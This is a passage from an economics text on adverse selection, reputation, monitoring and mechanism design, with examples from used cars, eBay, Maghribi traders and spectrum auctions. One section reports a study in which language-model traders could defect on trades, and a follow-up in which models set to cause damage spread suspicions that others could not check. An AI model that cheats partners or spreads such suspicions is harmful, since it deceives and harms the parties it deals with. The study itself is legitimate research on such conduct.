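Suppose a used car is worth *q* to its owner and 1.5*q* to a buyer, and *q* is spread evenly between 0 and 1,000. If everybody could see *q*, every car would change hands, for an average surplus of 250. But only the owner knows *q*. At a price of 800, owners will sell only cars worth less than 800 to them. Those cars are worth 400 to their owners on average, and so 600 to a buyer, who won't pay 800. If the price falls to 600, the better cars leave the market, and the rest are worth only 450 to a buyer. At any price *p*, the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 0.75*p* to a buyer, which is less than the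 price, so no cars are sold.

Economists call this *adverse selection*. Akerlof used it to measure the cost of dishonesty, which includes what cheats take from their victims, the honest business they drive away, and the effort of checking goods. He described Indian housewives picking through rice for stones that someone had added because they matched the grains in colour and shape.

Akerlof thought adverse selection explained why older Americans found it hard to buy medical insurance. When an insurer raises its premium, the healthiest customers leave first, and the average cost of covering the rest goes up. In a 1956 survey, hospital insurance covered 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31 percent of those over 65. The gap fits his theory but isn't a test of it, because many people over 65 had also lost the group insurance that came with a job.

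The collapse isn't inevitable. If cars were worth 2.5*q* to buyers, the average car offered at a price of 1,000 would be worth 1,250 to them, and every car would sell. Hidden quality does the most damage when the gains from trade are small compared with the differences in quality.

### Inspection and guarantees

A minimum standard can restore much of the market. Suppose a licensing rule keeps out the worst third of the cars. The rest are worth 667 on average to their owners and 1,000 to buyers, so all of them can sell at 1,000. The market then achieves 89 percent of the possible surplus, because trading the excluded cars would have added little. A standard that excluded only cars worth less than 100 to their owners would do much less, since no car worth more than 300 to its owner would sell. Established sellers may also use licensing to keep out rivals, as guilds did in Smith's day.

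Owners could instead pay for an inspection. Suppose a mechanic charges 50 to certify a car's exact quality, and a certified car sells for its full value to a buyer. The owner gains 0.5*q* from the sale before the fee, so he pays for a certificate if *q* is above 100. Nine in ten cars then sell. But the mechanic has to be honest too, and an owner who chooses and pays him would prefer one who rates cars generously.

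A guarantee makes the seller bear the risk. A promise to pay 400 if the engine fails within a year costs the seller 20 on average if the car has a 5 percent chance of failing, and 240 if it has a 60 percent chance. If buyers will pay 100 more for a guaranteed car, only the owner of the sound car gains by offering the guarantee. But the guarantee works only if the seller is still there to pay and a court can tell whether the engine failed and whose fault it was. A guarantee that a hamburger tastes good would be hard to enforce because a court couldn't easily tell whether the seller had broken it.

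### Paying sellers to stay honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps a seller honest when no court will help. They assumed that the seller places no value on honesty itself and that cheated customers tell everyone else.

Suppose a seller earns *m* in each period beyond what he could earn elsewhere. If he cheats, he saves *s* once, but customers find out by the next period and nobody buys from him again. At an interest rate of *r* per period, the future profit he would lose is worth *m*/*r* today. He therefore stays honest if

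*m*/*r* > *s*.

A period here is the time customers take to find out. The table uses an interest rate of 10 percent a year.

| Time before customers find out | Interest over that time | Extra profit needed per 100 saved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.18% | 0.18 |
| One year | 10% | 10 |
| Ten years | 159% | 159 |

A baker needs almost no extra profit to stay honest if his customers would notice sawdust in the bread within a week. A roofer who could save 1,000 by using materials that start leaking after ten years would need an extra 1,590 in profit on every roof to stay honest, and his customers would do better to hire an inspector than to pay that much more.

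Klein and Leffler's full model also assumes that a cheat wants to sell more, because each unit costs him less to make. A high enough price still keeps him honest unless cheating would let him expand enormously. At 5 percent interest, he would have to add more than 20 times his honest output.

This condition complicates the case for competition. When rivals push the price of bread down to the 2 it costs to make, *m* is zero, and a baker who can save 1 by using sawdust has nothing to lose by cheating. Buyers therefore have to pay more than the competitive price for quality they can't check. Klein and Leffler quote a similar observation from Smith, that goldsmiths earn more than equally skilled workmen because customers trust them with precious metals.

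Extra profit normally attracts new sellers, who bring the price down. Here new sellers can't undercut the price, because buyers who understand the bakers' costs take a low price as a sign of sawdust. Klein and Leffler argued that sellers compete instead by spending money on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a well-known name, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit the shop. Suppose a baker sells 100,000 loaves a year at 0.10 above cost, and customers take a year to notice sawdust. He earns an extra 10,000 a year, which is an ordinary 10 percent return on the 100,000 he spent building his name. If he cheats, he saves 100,000 on ingredients but loses the 100,000 he invested, so he gains nothing. The investment acts as a deposit that he forfeits by cheating.

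This could explain some advertising that tells customers nothing about the product. It also fits Akerlof's observation that American chain restaurants tend to be on highways between cities. A passing driver may never return to the same branch, but she may stop at another one, so the chain has a reason to treat her as well as it would a regular customer.

### What a good record earned on eBay

Sellers with good records usually differ from newcomers in other ways. They may write better descriptions or answer questions faster, so comparing the two groups' prices would exaggerate the value of the record. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem in *The value of reputation on eBay* by having one person sell under several names.

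John Swanson, a postcard dealer and one of the researchers, had ratings from more than 2,000 satisfied buyers on the auction site and one complaint. He opened seven new accounts with no ratings. He then paired similar lots of old postcards and chose at random which lot in each pair to sell under his established name. He listed the two lots two weeks apart, with the same information and starting price but slightly different layouts.

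Over 198 pairs of lots, buyers were willing to pay 8.1 percent more to the established name, with a margin of error running from just below zero to about 19 percent. The established name sold 63 percent of its lots, compared with 56 percent for the new names. Some of the difference may have come from old customers, because people who had rated Swanson before the experiment made up 17 percent of the bidders on his established account's lots and 11 percent on the others. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a seller's history matters, but weaker evidence that strangers pay more because of the published score.

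Complaints had no measurable effect. The researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative ratings on each. In 35 further pairs, accounts with complaints sold 40 percent of their lots, compared with 46 percent for accounts without them, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a sample. Resnick and colleagues suspected that buyers looked only at the total score beside each listing, which one complaint barely changed. They cite research by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, who found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003.

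Their theory also predicted that buyers wouldn't bother to leave ratings, since only later buyers benefit. About half left one anyway, which Resnick and colleagues compared to saying thank you. The system therefore depends partly on a courtesy that Klein and Leffler's model leaves out.

### Last sales, new names and fake reviews

A seller who is about to close has no future profit to lose. If everyone knows that a shop will close on 31 December, buyers will expect to be cheated that day and won't pay extra for quality. The shop then has nothing to lose by cheating on 30 December either, and the same reasoning runs back to the first day. Klein and Leffler pointed out that this reasoning requires buyers to know a date by which the seller will be gone. If they know only that he has a 20 percent chance of closing each year, reputation can still keep him honest, but at 10 percent interest the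 extra profit he must earn each year for every 100 he could save by cheating rises from 10 to 37.50. A seller who secretly plans to close can still cheat all his customers before he does.

Klein and Leffler also assumed that a cheat can't come back under a new name, but on eBay anyone could register again. If new names sold as well as old ones, a cheat would lose nothing by starting over, so buyers have to treat all newcomers, including honest ones, as possible cheats and pay them less.

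The discount on sales from Swanson's new accounts gives a rough idea of how well this deters cheating. Suppose a dealer sells 20 lots a week at $15 each and a good record adds $1.20 to each price. He could gain $300 by keeping one week's payments and sending nothing. If he then had to make 2,000 sales under a new name before earning the higher price again, he would lose about $2,400. Cheating pays only if he can keep it up for more than eight weeks before buyers find out, though the discount doesn't deter a seller who has no record yet.

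A record also has to be hard to fake. eBay accepted ratings only from the two sides of a completed auction, but people could still plant them. The researchers did so themselves, leaving complaints from invented accounts with no history, and eBay displayed these like any others. Faking Swanson's record would have taken much more work, because the score counted each buyer only once.

Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier tested how much such rules matter in *Promotional Reviews* (2014). They compared the same hotels' reviews on Expedia, where only customers could post, and TripAdvisor, where anyone could. An independent hotel has more to gain from a fake review than a branch of a chain, which shares its name with the other branches and would disgrace them too if caught. On TripAdvisor, independent hotels had relatively more glowing reviews than on Expedia, and their neighbours had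 relatively more bad ones. The researchers could not identify individual fakes, but honest reviewing seems unlikely to explain the difference between the sites.

### The Maghribi traders

In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders did business across the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Old Cairo might ask another trader in Palermo to sell his goods there. That trader could sell them for 100, report 80 and keep the difference.

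Greif (1993) argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that the merchants kept agents from cheating by acting as a coalition. They hired only one another, passed on news of cheating, and never again employed an agent who had cheated any member. If a cheat later worked as a merchant, other members could cheat him without harming their own reputations.

A boycott like this usually tempts members to break it, because the cheat may be the best agent available. In Greif's model they keep to it because an agent with a clean record is cheaper to hire. Suppose an agent in good standing works for five merchants and earns an extra 10 a year from each. If he cheats one, he loses all 50. An outcast works only for the merchant who breaks the boycott, and that merchant would have to pay him an extra 50 a year to give him as much to lose. The group therefore doesn't need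 to punish members for breaking the boycott.

Economists often cited the Maghribis as proof that complex trade can develop without courts. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) reexamined the evidence, which comes almost entirely from letters and documents stored in a synagogue in Old Cairo. They found that the traders used both Jewish and Muslim courts and formed legal partnerships that set out each partner's investment and share of the profits. In some debt disputes, the Muslim authorities sent soldiers to make the debtor pay. Edwards and Ogilvie concluded that none of Greif's examples showed a coalition at work.

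Greif replied in *Contract enforcement and institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, also in 2008. He argued that courts had only a marginal role in disputes between merchants and their agents abroad, and that his critics had relied on legal cases about other matters.

The two sides disagree more about who enforced agreements than about whether traders trusted one another. In the 2011 version of their paper, Edwards and Ogilvie accepted that some traders had networks of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements. The letters also support the idea that friends did business informally, often alongside a formal partnership. The most doubtful part of Greif's stronger claim is that merchants punished agents who had never cheated them personally. But a court in Cairo could do little about a price reported from Palermo unless somebody could prove what the goods had sold for. The traders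 probably relied on both courts and reputation, so they are a poor example of trade without law.

### Who monitors the monitor

Reputation works only if people can tell who was responsible. *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), by Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, examines work where this is difficult. When two men lift a heavy load into a truck together, the result doesn't show how hard each one lifted.

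Suppose ten men load ships and share the income equally. Each would work harder for an extra 30 a day, and his extra work would add 50 to the team's income. But he would get only 5 of that, so he doesn't bother, and the team misses a net gain of 200 a day. The men could hire somebody to watch them for 100 a day and still come out ahead. But if he earns a fixed salary, he has no more reason to watch carefully than they have to work harder, so they would need someone to watch him.

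Alchian and Demsetz proposed letting the monitor keep whatever is left after paying the others. He raises each man's wage by 30 to cover the extra effort, gains 50 from each, and keeps 200, or 100 after allowing for his time. If he stops watching and the men slow down, he still owes the wages, so he bears the loss. He also needs the right to hire and dismiss people, because otherwise he could see who was slacking but do nothing about it. Alchian and Demsetz saw this combination of rights as the essence of owning a firm.

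The monitor now has a reason to watch the workers but not to treat them fairly. He can gain by falsely accusing a man of slacking and docking his pay, so the workers still need a court, a union or another employer to go to. The official in Törbel who kept half of the fines for overgrazing was in a similar position, which is one reason it helped that the villagers could watch him too. In a large company, the profit belongs to thousands of shareholders, each of whom, as Smith said, has little reason to watch the directors. Alchian and Demsetz relied on competition to discipline the managers, including competition from outsiders who might take control of a badly run company.

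Monitors rarely see everything. If a worker gains 1 from a false claim and his employer checks one claim in ten, cheating is unprofitable only if he expects a penalty of more than 10 when caught, or more than 20 if the employer checks one in twenty. Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer and colleagues tested whether workers respond to these incentives in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002). They studied call centres whose staff solicited donations and earned more for each pledge they reported, even if it was made up. The company called donors back to check, and the researchers arranged for it to vary how much of the cheating it appeared to detect at different sites.

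A significant share of workers cheated more when detection seemed less likely, as the theory predicts. The company changed the monitoring deliberately, so this is strong evidence that monitoring deters some people. But a substantial share of workers didn't change their behaviour, and whether workers cheated more was related to how well they thought the company treated them. An employer who assumes that everyone cheats when unwatched will therefore pay for more monitoring than he needs.

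### AI traders that could defect

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares several remedies in one simulated market. Eighteen copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3 traded three goods. Each trader could make only one of the goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 from each unit it consumed of the other two. A trader that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or defect by taking the goods and giving nothing back.

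Ng and Shen instructed every trader to care only about its own total. Traders could send messages and see their own history with each partner. The researchers then added one formal mechanism at a time and ran each market for 200 rounds. Programs that always defected joined in three waves after round 50, and by the end they made up 16 of the 34 traders. The table shows the average gain per honest trader.

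| Mechanism added | How it worked | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | If both sides agree, software carries out the exchange or cancels it | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Traders drop some partners and request others | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | Warnings, then fines, then suspension | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | Messages and memory only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
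| Contracts | Whoever breaks a signed contract pays the victim 6 | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone sees a score for each trader | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | A victim pays 1 to complain; a guilty trader pays 5 and the victim gets 3 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Private punishment | A trader pays 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The market without a formal mechanism got worse as defectors arrived, but it didn't collapse. Its traders remembered who had cheated them, and the instructions gave the current round number but not the total number of rounds, so a trader who cheated could lose future trade.

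Mediation did best. Traders used it for 58 percent of their exchanges, and no one defected in the rest. It was free and took one step, whereas a contract had to be proposed, signed and carried out. Traders with contracts broke 21 percent of those that came due. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 8,330 under mediation and 12,563 with no mechanism.

The public scores had a flaw like the one that arises when traders can easily take new names. Every score started at the maximum of 1 and fell by only a tenth after a first defection, so a new defector looked as reliable as a trader with a perfect record unless others checked how many trades it had made. This flaw can't fully explain why the market with scores did worse, because that market was already behind before any defectors arrived.

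Traders who could punish cheats privately earned 40 percent less than traders without a mechanism, even in the first 50 rounds. Ng and Shen blame free-riding, since the trader who punishes a cheat pays the whole cost and everyone else shares the benefit. But if traders had refused to punish anyone, they should have done about as well as those without a mechanism. Private punishment therefore seems to have done harm, perhaps because traders spent money punishing one another or became more reluctant to trade.

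Each market ran only once, so the smaller differences may be chance. In a follow-up, Ng and Shen replaced the simple defectors in the mediated market with language models trying to do as much damage as possible. The most effective ones spread suspicions that honest traders couldn't check, and reduced the total by 13 percent. An early version accidentally raised it by 14 percent, which suggests that single runs can vary enough to make the gap between mediation and the next-best mechanism hard to interpret.

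The mediator also had an easier job than most real ones. It could make sure that both sides delivered, as an escrow service does, but it never had to check quality, because every unit of a good was identical. It was free to use, and nobody had to monitor it because it was incorruptible.

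## Mechanism design: writing the rules to get a chosen outcome

Ng and Shen found out which rules worked best by running a market under each of them. Mechanism design is the attempt to work this out in advance. Economists had usually taken the rules of a market as given and asked what self-interested people would do under them. The economist Leonid Hurwicz instead started with a desired outcome and asked which rules, if any, would lead self-interested people to produce it. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *The design of resource allocation mechanisms*, treated the structure of the economic system as an unknown to solve for.

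Hurwicz came to mechanism design through the 1930s dispute over central planning. As Maskin (2007) recounts in *Mechanism Design*, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner held that good planning could match or surpass markets, while Hayek and Ludwig von Mises denied it. Frustrated that neither side defined terms such as "decentralization", Hurwicz supplied precise definitions in papers of 1960 and 1972. Maskin, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with Hurwicz and Roger Myerson, reports a broad consensus that Hayek and Mises were right where there are many buyers and sellers and no significant externalities. Where either condition fails, designers can generally find rules that improve on the market.

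### Messages, outcomes and honest reports

A *mechanism* is a list of messages that people may send and a rule that turns those messages into an outcome. In an auction, the messages are bids, and the outcome is who gets the good and what everyone pays. In *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) distinguished these rules, which a designer can change, from people's preferences, which the designer can't.

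The designer needs information that only the participants have. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives the example of a good worth either 0 or 80 to its seller and either 20 or 100 to a buyer. All four combinations are equally likely, and each person knows only their own figure. A mediator asks for both figures and, if the buyer's is higher, sets a price halfway between them.

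This rewards lying, even though it seems fair. A seller who values the good at 0 and admits it will sell at 10 or at 50, for an average gain of 30. If she claims 80, she sells only half the time, but the price is 90, so her average gain rises to 45. A buyer who values the good at 100 has the same reason to claim 20. If both lie, the mediator sees 80 and 20 and calls off a trade that would have created a surplus of 100.

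Rules are *incentive compatible* if each participant does best by acting, or reporting, as the designer wants. Myerson's mediator can achieve this by changing the price of 10 to 20 and the price of 90 to 80, and by randomly cancelling one in six sales at those prices. The seller who values the good at 0 then expects 33.33 whether or not she lies, so she has no reason to. But the cancellations prevent some worthwhile trades.

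According to the *revelation principle*, a designer loses nothing by insisting on honest reports. If a set of rules leads to some outcome when each participant responds to the others as well as possible, then some other set of rules leads to the same outcome with everyone reporting honestly.

Suppose two people submit sealed bids for a good, the higher bidder wins and pays his own bid, and each person's value for the good is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Each does best to bid half his value if the other does the same. The designer could instead ask both people for their values and have software bid half of each reported value. If one reports truthfully, the other does best to do so too, because lying would only move his bid away from half his true value.

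A designer looking for the best rules therefore needs to search only among those that give people a reason to report honestly. If none of them achieves the designer's goal, no rules will. But honest reporting may not be the only equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) points out that the same rules may also have others with much worse outcomes.

### Why honesty is best in a second-price auction

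In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If three bakers bid 100, 80 and 50 for an oven, the highest bidder gets it and pays 80.

Let *v* be what the oven is worth to a baker and *h* the highest bid among his rivals. If he wins, he gains *v* − *h*, whatever he bid. He therefore wants to win when *h* is below *v* and lose when it is above, and bidding exactly *v* achieves both.

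Bidding more than *v* changes the result only if *h* lies between *v* and his bid, and then he pays more than the oven is worth to him. If his value is 100 and he bids 120, he loses 10 when the best rival bids 110. Bidding less than *v* changes the result only if *h* lies between his bid and *v*, and then he misses a gain. If he bids 70 and the best rival bids 80, he misses a gain of 20. Bidding *v* is therefore best whatever the others do, so he doesn't have to guess their bids.

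The seller doesn't lose by this on average. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, she expects 33.33 whether the winner pays his own bid or the other's. Myerson proved in 1981 that this holds much more generally.

The seller can raise her average revenue to 41.67 by refusing to sell below 50. But a quarter of the time neither bidder reaches 50, and she keeps a good that is worth nothing to her. The average surplus falls from 66.67 to 58.33, so the rules that are best for the seller don't produce the largest total surplus.

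### Charging people for the losses they cause

The baker who wins the oven pays 80, the amount it was worth to the rival who would otherwise have had it. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended this idea to public projects in the early 1970s. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, each participant pays an amount equal to the loss his presence causes the others.

Suppose a bridge would cost a village council 90. It is worth 60 to the miller, 35 to the baker and 15 to the weaver, 110 in all. The council asks each of them what the bridge is worth to him and builds it if the total exceeds 90. The baker and the weaver together would report only 50, so the council wouldn't build without the miller's report. With his report, the council spends 90 on something worth 50 to the others, so he pays the difference of 40. By the same reasoning, the baker pays 15. The weaver pays nothing, because the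 council would have built the bridge without him.

The value the miller reports affects whether the council builds the bridge, but not what he pays if it does. He wants the bridge if it is worth more than 40 to him, and an honest report gets it built in exactly those cases.

The payments come to 55, so the council is 35 short. It could instead charge everybody 30 and apply the rule to what remains of each person's value. The bridge is then worth 30 to the miller, 5 to the baker and −15 to the weaver. The miller's report outweighs a combined loss of 10 to the others, so he pays 10 extra.

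| | Worth of bridge | Payment with no fixed charge | Payment with a fixed charge of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Baker | 35 | 15 | 30 |
| Weaver | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 110 | 55 | 100 |

Now the council collects 10 too much, and it can't simply hand the money back. If the three shared it equally, the weaver could raise his share from 3.33 to 6.67 by reporting 5 instead of 15, because that would raise the miller's extra payment to 20. The weaver also pays 30 for a bridge worth 15 to him, so the council has to make participation compulsory.

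In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a way to balance the budget, but some people would still rather stay out under their rules. If everyone must agree voluntarily, the chance of funding a project falls towards zero as the group grows. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that this may explain why English villages enclosed fields and drained marshes long before French villages, which required unanimity. The example fits the theory, though the two countries also differed in other ways.

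Collusion is a more serious weakness. Suppose the bridge is worth 35 to the miller, 35 to the baker and 5 to the weaver. It shouldn't be built, because its total value of 75 is less than its cost of 90. But if the miller and the baker both claim 100, the council builds it, and neither pays anything beyond the fixed charge because the other's claim would have been enough to get it built. Each gains 5, and the weaver loses 25.

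Bidders can sometimes collude without talking. When an auction sells many units at one price, each bidder can bid high for a certain share and nothing beyond it. This deters the others from trying to take more and lets everyone buy cheaply. The economist Paul Klemperer found this kind of collusion in many real auctions, including Britain's electricity market.

### A limit on trade between two people

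Suppose a seller's cost *c* and a buyer's value *v* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each knows only their own figure. They would both gain from trading whenever *v* exceeds *c*. Myerson and Satterthwaite's *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) proved that no rules can secure every such trade if people take part voluntarily and no outsider contributes money. The proof covers any case where the ranges of possible costs and values overlap and every figure within them is possible.

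Charging people for the losses they cause would secure every worthwhile trade. The buyer would pay *c*, which is what the seller gives up, and the seller would receive *v*, which is what the buyer gets. But each would then gain *v* − *c*, twice the surplus between them, and an outsider would have to supply the difference. Averaged over all pairs, including those who don't trade, this subsidy is

∫₀¹ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 1/6,

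where *d* is the gap between value and cost. That is as large as the entire possible surplus, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy is enough.

To find the best rule without a subsidy, consider what honesty costs. If a seller with cost *c* can trade, every seller with a lower cost could pose as her to get a better price, so the rules must leave those sellers enough profit to make lying pointless. A fraction *c* of sellers have lower costs, and this adds *c* to the profit that sellers must receive. Similarly, a fraction 1 − *v* of buyers have higher values and could pose as a buyer with value *v*. A trade yields only *v* − *c*, so on average, over the trades that take place,

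*v* − *c* ≥ *c* + (1 − *v*), or *v* − *c* ≥ 1/2.

If people trade only when the gap is at least *t*, the average gap among their trades is (1 + 2*t*)/3. This reaches 1/2 when *t* = 1/4. The best rule therefore allows a trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. Its average surplus is the same integral taken from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64.

| Rule | Pairs who trade | Average surplus | Share of the maximum |
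|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade (needs a subsidy) | 50% | 1/6 | 100% |
| Gap of at least 1/4 | 28% | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 25% | 1/8 | 75% |
| Rule most profitable for a broker: gap of at least 1/2 | 12.5% | 1/12 | 50% |

The best rule loses 44 percent of the worthwhile trades but only 16 percent of the surplus, because the lost trades are the least valuable. A simple auction can achieve this. The buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. In one equilibrium, a seller with cost *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *v* bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12, although people who expect different behaviour may do much worse. If the cost is 0.30 and the value is 0.50, the seller asks for 0.45, the buyer bids 0.42, and they miss a gain of 0.20.

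This limits what bargaining can do even when it costs nothing to talk. Coase's factory and its neighbours may fail to agree if neither side knows what the filter or the smoke costs the other. The resulting loss shrinks as the number of traders grows. According to *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, partners with private information can divide a business efficiently as long as nobody owns too large a share. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, found that even two traders can sometimes trade efficiently if what a good is worth to them in money depends on their wealth.

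### Markets that economists designed

A government that gives a radio licence to the wrong company can't count on resale to correct the mistake, since that company and a more suitable buyer may fail to agree on a price. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission once awarded mobile licences by lottery, but in 1994 it began auctioning them under rules that economists had helped write.

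The Federal Communications Commission's most ambitious auction, in 2016 and 2017, bought broadcasting rights from television stations and sold the freed spectrum to mobile companies. The price offered to each station started high and fell, and the owner could leave at any point. The owner of a single station did best to stay until the offer fell below what the station was worth to him, for much the same reason that bidding one's true value is best in a second-price auction. The commission paid 175 stations about $10 billion and sold the spectrum for almost $20 billion.

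The difference between these sums suggests that the spectrum moved to more valuable uses, but it doesn't suggest that other rules would have done worse. Ulrich Doraszelski, Katja Seim and colleagues showed in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (2017) that owners of several stations could get around the rules and profit by withholding some stations to raise the price of the rest.

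Kidney exchange works without prices, because paying for organs is illegal in nearly every country. A patient may have a relative who is willing to donate but incompatible. Two such pairs can swap donors. In *Kidney Exchange* (2004), Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver designed rules for larger swaps. Under these rules, patients have no reason to misreport which kidneys they would accept. American hospitals now carry out about a thousand exchange transplants a year.

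Kidney exchange rules that make honesty best for patients can still fall short, because hospitals decide which patients take part and have incentives of their own. They can match their easiest pairs internally and send only the difficult ones to the national exchanges. Nikhil Agarwal, Itai Ashlagi and colleagues estimated in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (2019) that correcting this and related problems could increase transplants by 30 to 63 percent.

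### Auctions among AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes auctions to settle conflicts between AI agents that serve different people. Every user would receive the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would bid for computing power, data, specialised tools or priority in a queue. If two agents wanted the same holiday flat, one could give way in return for currency to spend on something its user cared about more.

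The proposal draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose *envy test* requires that nobody prefer another person's purchases and unspent money to their own. It also resembles the second welfare theorem, in which a government redistributes and then lets people trade. Issuing new currency avoids the difficulty of finding a tax that doesn't change people's behaviour.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets don't guarantee equal results, because better agents may bid more skilfully. Suppose two users start with 100 each, and their agents buy identical computing time, one for 20 and the other for 35. The second user has 65 left and would rather have the first user's 80, so the auction fails the envy test. People without agents would also need some other way to be heard.

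The currency poses a further difficulty. Honest bidding is best in a second-price auction partly because bidders can use whatever they don't spend. If credits expire at midnight, an agent has no reason to save any at 11:59, so its bid no longer shows how much its user wants the good. Tomašev and colleagues suggest releasing new credits regularly, so whether and when old credits expire would matter a great deal. They proposed a design but did not test the auctions.

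Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) did test an auction in *Economy of Minds*, though for a different purpose. Their AI agents bid for the right to carry out the next step of a shared task. All the agents run on the same language model, but each has its own instructions, which include when to offer to act. Of those that offer, the highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The last agent to act collects the reward.

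Suppose a planner bids 2, a solver bids 5, a checker bids 8, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 5, the solver pays 5 and receives 8, and the checker pays 8 and receives 10. Each profits by leaving the problem in a state worth more to the next agent. Agents also pay rent, and the system removes those that run out of money. It replaces them with variations on the richest agents or corrected versions of the failures.

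When a new agent first offers to act, the system permanently sets its bid just above its rivals' bids, which guarantees it a trial. An agent whose bid is too high loses money and disappears, so the process resembles Alchian's survival of profitable firms more than Vickrey's honest bidding. Qi and colleagues tried letting the language model set the bids, but fixed bids worked better.

| Task | One unrestricted agent | Agent economy, average | Agent economy, best run |
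|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 51.9% | 43.9% | 57.0% |
| Financial research | 45.0% | 52.5% | 65.0% |

On the mathematics problems, the group improved greatly with practice from a starting score of 15.9 percent, but only its best run beat the single agent. Its average is more respectable given that its members could write only short answers. The group also beat a single agent at designing computations for a chip, by about 9 percent on a combined measure of energy and delay.

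The auction contributed less than the turnover of agents did. In financial research, the average fell from 52.5 to 48.0 percent without the auction, to 33.5 percent when the system stopped copying successful agents, and to 26.0 percent when it stopped correcting failed ones. The drop without the auction is small compared with the variation between runs. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the team tested groups of 10 to 17 agents and still plans to compare them with a single model given the same amount of computing. Until then, it is unclear whether the economy uses that computing efficiently.

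Letting agents learn their bids creates other problems. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), agents made money overall but increasingly bid too low. As competition reduced profits, the learning method scored each win against earlier, more profitable ones and so counted it as a failure.

### Whether a designed outcome is still unintended

A designed market can still satisfy the invisible-hand claim because its designer isn't a participant. The baker in the second-price auction wants an oven and doesn't care whether it goes to whoever values it most, even if the auctioneer chose the rules to get that outcome.

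Often the designer doesn't intend a particular outcome either, because he doesn't know which one is best. In an example from Maskin, an energy authority must choose one fuel for two people, Alice and Bob. How they rank the fuels depends on whether they care more about the present or the future. Alice and Bob know which they care about more, but the authority doesn't.

| What matters more | Alice | Bob |
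|---|---|---|
| The present | Gas, oil, coal, nuclear | Nuclear, oil, coal, gas |
| The future | Nuclear, gas, coal, oil | Oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that both rank first or second, which means oil in the first case and gas in the second. If it asks them which case holds and tosses a coin between oil and gas when they disagree, Alice will always answer "the future", because she always prefers gas to oil. Bob will always answer "the present".

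The authority can solve this by changing what happens when they disagree. It picks coal if only Alice says "the present", and nuclear if only Bob does. When the present matters more, Bob does best to say so whatever Alice says, since he prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. Alice then also tells the truth, because she prefers oil to nuclear. When the future matters more, similar reasoning leads both to say so, and they get gas. The authority satisfies both of them, as it intended, without having to know which fuel would do that.

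In the Economy of Minds, Qi and colleagues rewarded agents only for beating the previous best chip result. The agents repeatedly arrived at a known efficient pattern for storing partial sums, although nobody had put it in their instructions.

This answers part of Smith's objection to statesmen who direct other people's capital, since a good mechanism uses what people know instead of overruling it. But somebody still chooses the goal. The seller who refuses bids below 50 and the broker who blocks most worthwhile trades also lead participants to ends they don't intend, and those ends are the seller's and the broker's own. Maskin notes that the seller often gets to choose the rules of an auction. Whether an outcome is good for society therefore depends on who wrote the rules and what they wanted, not on whether the participants intended it.

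Somebody also has to enforce the rules. Hurwicz objected to the common view that an equilibrium enforces itself, because participants who have no better move within the rules may still gain by breaking them. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, an auctioneer who opens bids of 100 and 80 can invent a third bid of 99 and collect 19 more. An inspector could check the bids, but he might take a bribe, and so might whoever checks on him.

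Hurwicz thought this regress could end. Voters can dismiss a corrupt official's supervisor, and three guards can watch one another in a circle. He also believed that some people, whom he called "intervenors", refuse to act corruptly because of their own ethical standards and have enough influence to restrain others.

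## Whether self-interest is enough: law, morals and crowding out

Hurwicz's intervenors turn down bribes that would make them richer, so they don't fit a theory in which everyone pursues their own gain. A bolder version of the invisible-hand claim is that under good enough rules nobody, not even the judges and officials who enforce them, has to care about anyone else.

### A society of merchants

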